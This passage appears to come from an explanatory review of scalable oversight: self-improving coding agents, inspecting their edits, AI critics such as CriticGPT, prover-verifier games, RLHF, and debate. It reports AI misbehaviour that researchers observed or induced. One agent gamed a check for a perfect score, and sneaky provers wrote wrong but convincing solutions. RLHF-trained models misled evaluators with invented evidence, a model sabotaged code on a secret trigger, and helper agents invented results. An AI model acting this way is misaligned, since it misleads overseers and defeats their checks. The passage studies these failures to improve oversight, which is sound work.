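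The archive mattered a lot. Without it, when each edit built on the latest working version, the SWE-bench score reached only 23%. When the initial agent made all the edits, the score reached 39%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, these two versions scored 14% and 28%, while the full system scored 38%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably does not explain its lead.

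### Where results stand in 2026

Later systems keep the archive and the tests but change other parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the performance of all their descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the agent more evidence before it edits itself. It can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its own failure with an attempt by an agent from another line of descent. They ran both methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used.

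| System | Language model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The Mendel agent started well above the Darwin agent's final score, so newer language models probably account for most of the difference between the two. Self-editing took the Mendel agent from 41 solved tasks to 47, three more than the Huxley agent. That lead is weak evidence because the experiments were too expensive to repeat many times. On Polyglot, the Mendel agent improved much more, from 50.8% to about 93%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley agent.

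*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the agent edit the procedure that generates its changes. The original assumes that an agent that gets better at coding will usually get better at reprogramming itself, which does not hold for other skills. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the original scores almost nothing outside coding unless people adapt it by hand. The new version raised its score at designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot from 0.060 to 0.372, but on Polyglot it only matched the original. The new version also gives overseers more to follow, because an edit can now change how the system makes all its later edits.

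Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Wen concludes that existing studies do not show that self-improvement is unrestricted or reliably accelerates, and names independent validation as one of the main constraints.

### What people can inspect

Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as having human oversight, but no edit had to wait for a person's approval. They monitored the scores and the code while the system tested new agents and added them to the archive by itself. A reviewer could have read every version before it became a parent. The system produced eighty agents in two weeks, fewer than six a day, and the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent fill about 14 pages of the paper. It is harder to say how much the reviewer would have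 learned from reading them.

The benchmark score measures how often an agent completes one kind of task, and it can rise while the agent gets worse at similar work. The Huxley agent that gained 27 points on Polyglot lost about 3 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, although the Mendel agent gained 10. The score also doesn't cover security flaws in the agent's own code unless someone writes a test for them.

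Agents can also fit a test too closely. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and edits for memorised answers and found none. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding a test makes it harder to tailor an agent to it, but doesn't widen what the test measures.

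In a side experiment with a different scoring rule, one agent earned a perfect score on a check without doing what the check was for. People discovered this through the record of code changes, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers. Another agent made some real progress on the problem but scored lower, so anyone judging by score alone would have preferred the wrong agent. The misleading agent was only two edits away from the initial agent. Such an edit would be harder to find in a long series of edits, especially for a reader who didn't already suspect a fault.

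Most individual edits are easy to read. One replaced the command for overwriting a file with a command that swaps one piece of text for another and fails if the text to be replaced appears more than once. Predicting how such an edit will affect the agent's behaviour is much harder, because the effect depends on when and how a language model uses the command. The best scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%. The best scaffold from the Polyglot run more than doubled o3-mini's score on that benchmark, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 1.3 points. Reading every line of both scaffolds would have given a reviewer little basis for predicting these differences.

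Sandboxes and time limits restrict the damage an agent can do during the experiment, but they provide little evidence of how it would behave with wider access. Liu and colleagues ran their agents without a network connection and let them read, but not alter, the host computer's files. They warn that a bad edit can persist in an agent's descendants, and they want a new safety review before anyone uses such agents outside a sandbox. They did not do a dedicated safety audit of the agents they evolved.

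### Tracing a result to its cause

The archive also records which agent came from which, so a reader can trace any version back to the first. Sheth and colleagues argue that such tracing is difficult in open-ended systems. A small change early in a search can send it down a different path. To reproduce a result, someone would have to recreate the system's internal states and all the feedback it received. Overseers often look for a cause by changing one condition and comparing the outcomes, but in an open-ended system the effects of that change are hard to separate from the effects of everything the system discovers afterward.

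The Darwin Gödel Machine is an easier case than the one Sheth and colleagues have in mind, because it has a fixed benchmark as its target. Its three Polyglot runs reached similar scores but may have produced different agents, and randomness in the language models' output makes an exact repeat unlikely. The archive partly makes up for this, because people can rerun any agent in it and read its code without repeating the search.

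Finding out which edits were responsible for an improvement takes more work. Suppose the best agent differs from the first by ten edits. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so removing each edit in turn and retesting would cost $3,500. But two edits may be useful only together, and testing every combination of the ten would take 1,024 tests and cost about $358,000. Many of those combinations would not run, since later edits often rely on earlier ones.

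Sheth and colleagues suggest letting people filter which artifacts a system may build on. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this could mean that a person approves each new parent. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents, so a reviewer who rejected weaker versions would have cut it off. Reviewers would do better to ignore the score and reject only edits that look unsafe, but an edit's consequences may become clear only several generations later.

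### When a programmed evaluator is enough

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also uses language models to propose changes to code, but it looks for a better program for a problem that people have set and does not rewrite itself. People write an evaluator in advance that runs and scores every candidate, and the result is code they can read.

Such searches can produce far more candidates than anyone could study. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, needed about a million iterations to find a new rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. An evaluator for this problem is simple to write. It checks that every item is in exactly one container and that no container is too full, then counts the containers. Someone packing a particular set of items can accept the best result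 without understanding how the rule works.

Using the rule on tomorrow's items requires a little more trust. The evaluator can confirm that each new packing is valid, but a low count on past items does not guarantee a low count on future ones. If the containers are lorries, the rule may also put an engine block on top of a crate of glasses, and the evaluator will pass that load because nobody programmed it to check weight. A person who reads the rule may notice that it uses only the items' sizes. Readable code is valuable here because it lets people look for requirements they left out of the evaluator.

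People can therefore rely on an evaluator instead of understanding a result if the evaluator tests everything they care about in the result and they can run it before each use. The candidate must also be unable to tamper with the evaluator, or a high score may only mean that the candidate interfered with the scoring. A benchmark for a coding agent falls well short of testing everything people care about, because it covers only some of the jobs they might give the agent. A new job may come with no test at all. The agent can also do harm while it works, before there is a finished result to evaluate.

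### AI judges of what is interesting

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both pursue goals that people chose in advance. A search without a fixed goal needs another way to decide which artifacts deserve more attention. Simple measures of novelty are a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + n) in their selection rule a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on how many working children an agent has, so an agent that differs trivially from its parent could receive the full bonus.

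Before the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and other researchers developed OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), which uses a language model to make the decision. Nobody has managed to put what people find worthwhile into a formula, but language models may have absorbed some sense of it because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. The model takes the place of the human observer in the formal definition.

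Sheth and colleagues object that the stand-in's ratings of what is interesting may not match what people value. The search could then produce artifacts that are new but misleading, uninformative or repetitive, and people will find these flaws harder to notice as the artifacts become more complex. Even a stand-in whose ratings usually match people's can fill an archive mostly with dull artifacts. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 candidates would interest people, and that the stand-in correctly classifies 95% of the interesting candidates and 95% of the dull ones. It will accept about 9 or 10 interesting candidates and about 50 dull ones. Only about one in six of the accepted artifacts would interest people, and the search then builds on all of them.

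Present systems are probably less accurate than that on difficult judgments. One task in *Hyperagents* was to predict whether an AI conference would accept a paper. The Decoder reports a score of 0.710 on papers held back for testing, compared with 0.630 for an established baseline. The researchers could calculate these scores only because human reviewers had already judged the papers.

The match can also worsen over time. People lose interest in ideas they have seen often, and their taste changes as they learn, while a language model's preferences stay fixed once its training ends. One alternative is to keep updating the judge. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer evolves together with the coding agent. The reviewer may keep pace with the agent, but people must then oversee a second changing system, which may share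 the first one's errors.

Human taste may also shift toward what the judge selects. Sheth and colleagues warn that people who spend a long time with machine-made artifacts may adapt their preferences to them. Agreement between the judge and its users would then rise even if the judge had not improved. A fairer test would use people who have not seen the judge's selections and show them a random sample of everything the system produced, including what the judge rejected. When only one in a hundred artifacts is interesting, those people would have to read many dull ones to find what the judge missed.

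## AI critics that help people find errors

*AI-assisted evaluation* uses AI to criticise, explain, summarise or check artifacts, but a person, rather than a language model, decides which ones are interesting. It relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer may read a program for an hour without noticing that it crashes on an empty file. If an AI critic points this out, the reviewer can check within a minute by running the program on an empty file. Such help could reduce the time and skill needed to judge each artifact, provided that the critic finds most of the serious flaws and people can recognise when a reported flaw isn't real.

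### Questioning an unreliable assistant

The simplest form of help is conversation, which Bowman and colleagues used in their 2022 sandwiching trial. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from secondary-school to professional level, and the other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story question, too little time to read the story, so they needed the assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters, to find the relevant passages.

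| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

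The participants did better than the assistant by cross-examining it. They learned to trust it on plain facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, they found it useful to ask about each answer option separately and clear the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text. A quotation is useful even from an unreliable source because the reader can check it.

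The assistant also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. An overseer who rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed all of these errors.

Two design choices make the trial easier than real oversight. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, although accuracy barely improved from the first half of the questions to the second. They also excluded one participant per task who had scored far above the others without help, at 84% and 89%. This is defensible because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but it removes the people most likely to do worse with the assistant than without it. Bowman and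 colleagues don't think plain conversation is good enough for high-stakes decisions.

### A code critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied work that OpenAI was already paying people to do, rather than quizzes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who misses a bug therefore rewards buggy code. To help raters, the researchers trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reads a question and an answer and comments on the passages it flags as faulty.

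Training a critic is hard because of the same shortage of reliable judgment. A rater who can't find the bugs in code can't tell whether a critique has missed any. To address this, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several AI critiques of the altered code alongside their own description. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect that raters disagree more about critiques when they have no known bug to compare them with.

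When CriticGPT reviews a program, it generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

r + λ·n

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. Raising λ gives longer critiques that catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would help raters most.

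Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code in which ChatGPT had made its own mistakes. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they made fewer comments than the critic and sometimes did not know a particular library. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely do better. Both sets of code contain only bugs that a person had planted or already caught, so the results provide little evidence about bugs that nobody has noticed.

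The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft to edit. These teams wrote much more complete reviews than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped by removing bad comments, so the teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though still more than people working alone. CriticGPT made fewer such complaints than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as still quite high. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so the critic's list may have drawn their attention away from flaws it left out.

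In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw flawless-rated examples without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% comes only from examples that it had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the examples, the serious errors it found would amount to 6% of the total, the same rate that second raters reached without it. They would still have had to reread only a quarter of the examples. Some second raters may also have marked an example down because the critique was persuasive.

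The models in both trials, an assistant from 2022 and the GPT-4 critic CriticGPT from 2024, are now several generations old. CriticGPT also reviewed only short pieces of code, whereas coding agents now edit whole repositories. Newer critics should catch more errors, but their own errors may also be more convincing, and neither trial measured how well people would cope with that.

### Training a system to write answers people can check

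A critic has to work with whatever the original system writes, but developers can also train that system for *legibility*, so that a person or a weaker model can follow and check its answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by rewarding a model only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions written before this training.

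The remedy is a game between two models. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how convincing they are. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the *helpful* prover it should write solutions that are correct and convincing, and as the *sneaky* prover it should write solutions that are wrong and convincing. The ideal outcome has two properties:

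- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed for an approximation. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
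2. They train the prover against this verifier, assigning it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training material and begin again.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- R = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
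- R = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- R = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A helpful prover whose solution has V′ = 2 gains 2 if the solution is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. The prover loses 1 for a solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, whether it is correct or wrong. The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked worse. They suspect that the prover came to write in a different style for each role, so the verifier could recognise the style without learning to find the mistakes.

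Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. People given 45 seconds also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's and just as easy to check. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

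Answers written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because people took no part in the training. Unfortunately, people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive training rounds. This second result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, it is a real danger. The helpful and sneaky provers are one network with different instructions, so anyone who has the helpful prover also has a model trained to write wrong solutions that people tend to accept.

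The verifier must also be the right size. The training worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and produced weak, illegible provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures. People can't be placed on this scale, so nobody can say in advance what size of verifier would best stand in for them.

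The game needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, and Kirchner and colleagues leave open how to play it without known answers. Its soundness condition also covers only provers of the same kind as the one in training, so it does not cover a more capable successor.

### When training rewards approval

The helpful prover was rewarded for being correct as well as convincing. But RLHF rewards whatever the raters approve of, so a model can do well by making its mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer QuALITY questions, now with two options each, and to argue for its choice. They trained another of the same size to write programs for difficult coding problems.

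Wen and colleagues trained the story model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. They rewarded the coding model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This rule imitated their student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

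The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
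| Stories, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. Readers had two options, so random guessing would have given a 50% error rate, and readers in the first row did worse than that.

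The trained story model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The trained coding model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students devised, and its code was more tangled and harder to follow. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, their errors misled people far less often.

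The size of the effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they object to how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The judgments of the 45 evaluators may therefore still show how badly people can judge a model trained with a faulty reward. The figures are not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, because even without the bugs, two easy tests are a crude substitute for human approval.

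The same study suggests that tests on planted faults can overstate how well a critic finds a model's own mistakes. Other researchers had trained a model to sabotage its code on a secret signal, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity could identify the sabotage almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues built a similar detector and confirmed that it worked on the sabotaged code, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own trained model. CriticGPT did transfer from planted bugs to ChatGPT's own mistakes, though contractors preferred its critiques by a smaller margin on these.

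### Shared blind spots

Suppose a set of programs contains 100 flaws. A person working alone misses 50 of them and an AI critic misses 20. The number that gets past both depends on how many of the same flaws they miss.

| How the misses overlap | Flaws that pass both |
|---|---|
| They never miss the same flaw | 0 |
| Their misses are independent | 10 |
| The person also misses everything the AI misses | 20 |

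If the misses are independent, the person catches half of the flaws the AI overlooks. In the last row the person catches none of them, so 20 flaws pass, as many as if the AI worked alone. Overlapping misses also limit the benefit of adding a second AI critic. If the second critic also misses 20 flaws, the two together would miss 4 if their misses were independent, but 20 if they missed the same flaws.

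These figures assume that people act on every genuine warning. In the independent case, the AI catches 40 flaws that the person would have missed. If the person wrongly dismisses a quarter of those warnings, another 10 flaws get through and the total is again 20. Invented bugs make this more likely, since someone who has just investigated several false alarms has some reason to skim the next comment.

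Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. A standard formula is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

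where two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose they in fact agree on 91% of questions. Then k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and the two models are wrong together on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

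A study of models available by early 2025 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using a critic from a different company is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, and may become weaker as models improve. The study compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether AI critics miss the same flaws as people. There is some reason to expect that they do, because critics such as CriticGPT learn from human ratings, and raters cannot reward a critic for finding a flaw they fail to recognise. One way to find out is to plant flaws and record which ones the person misses and which the AI misses. This measures the overlap directly, at least for flaws of that kind.

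Similarity also biases AI judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%).

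An AI critic built on the same model as the system it reviews is convenient and cheap, but it would itself make some of the errors it most needs to find.

### AI reviewers of AI research

In all of these trials, the researchers knew the right answer or the location of a bug, but a research paper has no answer key. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data.

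Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for the language model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the tables paper 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents had done all the engineering without help, and both authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But they criticized the agents' research judgment, saying the agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too quickly. In the tables paper, the agent tried several ways of detecting the change from the model's internal activity, failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. The author who reviewed it called this "a huge leap". Both authors also found the writing nearly impenetrable.

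While they worked, the agents could get criticism from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and from three outside reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reports contained most of the authors' main objections.

| Paper | Objection from an original author | Final report of the agent's own AI reviewer |
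|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits under study look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make an unusually easy case |
| Personas | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the style |
| Tables | A few failed attempts cannot support the general conclusion | Six failed statistics do not show that the approach has no advantage |
| Tables | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what people already thought |

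The automated reviews caught most of what was wrong, but the papers still failed. One reason is that the reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them as roughly equal. The verdicts were also too mild. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "Weak Reject", which suggests the paper needs some repairs, when the authors thought the approach itself was wrong. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

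The two agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw much the same failures.

A human supervisor might have used the same reviews better. The first review gave the personas paper 3 out of 10, which could have led the supervisor to question the whole design. But the supervisor would have needed to know which of the many complaints was fatal, and that takes much of the expertise the reviewer was supposed to supply. A critic that ranked its objections by importance would help more than one that found a few more flaws.

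Simple factual checks worked better. The researchers read the logs and found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which was told to double-check its helpers, corrected all five before the final draft. Whether an experiment produced a certain number has a definite answer, as does whether code contains a bug.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, and they disclose this as a possible bias. To let others judge for themselves, the researchers published the reviews and the detailed logs of the project whose original paper is now public.

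Because both papers were poor, the study can't show how well the AI reviewers recognise good work. A reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the authors both times. The same doubt applies to an AI model's sceptical verdict on a released mathematical proof, which a later section describes. To resolve it, researchers would need to give the AI reviewers a mix of papers that experts had accepted and rejected, without revealing the experts' decisions. Each paper would need a grader who knew the question well, and Kirgis and colleagues estimate that such a review takes an expert days.

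## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An AI reviewer can bury a fatal flaw in a long list of minor ones. In a *debate*, a critic wins or loses on whether it can defend a flaw it raises, and the system that produced the work can respond. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly.

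Two AI systems of roughly equal ability see a question and each state an answer. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Developers would use the verdicts as rewards in training, and the trained system could then answer questions without a debate.

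*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a large change to a program. In the example, Alice has written the code and Bob reviews it.

1. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. Bob picks one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library does not behave as Alice says.
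4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up a version number and never reads the rest of the code. If every claim about a program rests on ten smaller claims, and those on ten more, there are 10,000 claims four levels down. A debate follows a single path to one of them. That is enough only if Bob attacks the weakest point he can find, because the judge won't hear about any others. Irving and colleagues therefore want a single proven flaw to decide the debate, and they treat switching to a new line of argument as an admission of defeat. They concede that judges may find this unnatural. A judge who hears a moving argument and a misleading one may still believe the first.

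Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They think this claim needs to be tested in each setting.

### Why a short debate can settle a long argument

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If one powerful system may hand H some evidence to check, the class grows to NP. With two debaters, the answer to a question q is yes if

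∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice can win if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge H decides in her favour. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets H settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

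Counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a weaker judge. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 above. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. She splits it again, and after a few more rounds she has to defend the claim that one particular number, say 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge has done some addition and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so a count up to a billion takes only about 30 rounds.

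The theorem rests on assumptions that real debates will not meet. It assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie. It also assumes that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. The theorem allows a different procedure for each problem, but nobody can choose how a human judge thinks. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The theorem shows that debate can settle questions the judge couldn't settle alone, but it doesn't show that people are good enough judges.

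### Experiments in which the judge lacks information

In 2018 few systems could outperform people at tasks worth debating. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that their advantage came from knowing more instead of thinking better. They tried this with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

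With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. After a debate over six pixels, it sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% after a debate. In these debates, the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. Without that requirement, and with any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

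Experiments with text mostly used long stories from the QuALITY dataset. In the earliest, people debated for only one or two turns, and their arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a story that the judge could not see. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate after a debate when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in the human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can expose this.

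In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues then got better results from AI debaters, again with a story hidden from the judges. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, who became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

All these judges could have understood the missing material if someone had shown it to them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the earlier gains must have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge. That is useful to a busy reader, but an overseer who has the whole artifact and cannot follow it needs a different kind of help.

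### Experiments in which nothing is hidden

The 2024 paper *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where Zachary Kenton and his colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also easy to beat if the adviser must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

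Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. One model proposes a solution it considers correct, and a critic may agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole task and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers score the judge on how well it identifies both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The table compares debate with a version without a critic.

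| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

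The effects in the second and third rows are indistinguishable from zero. With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before.

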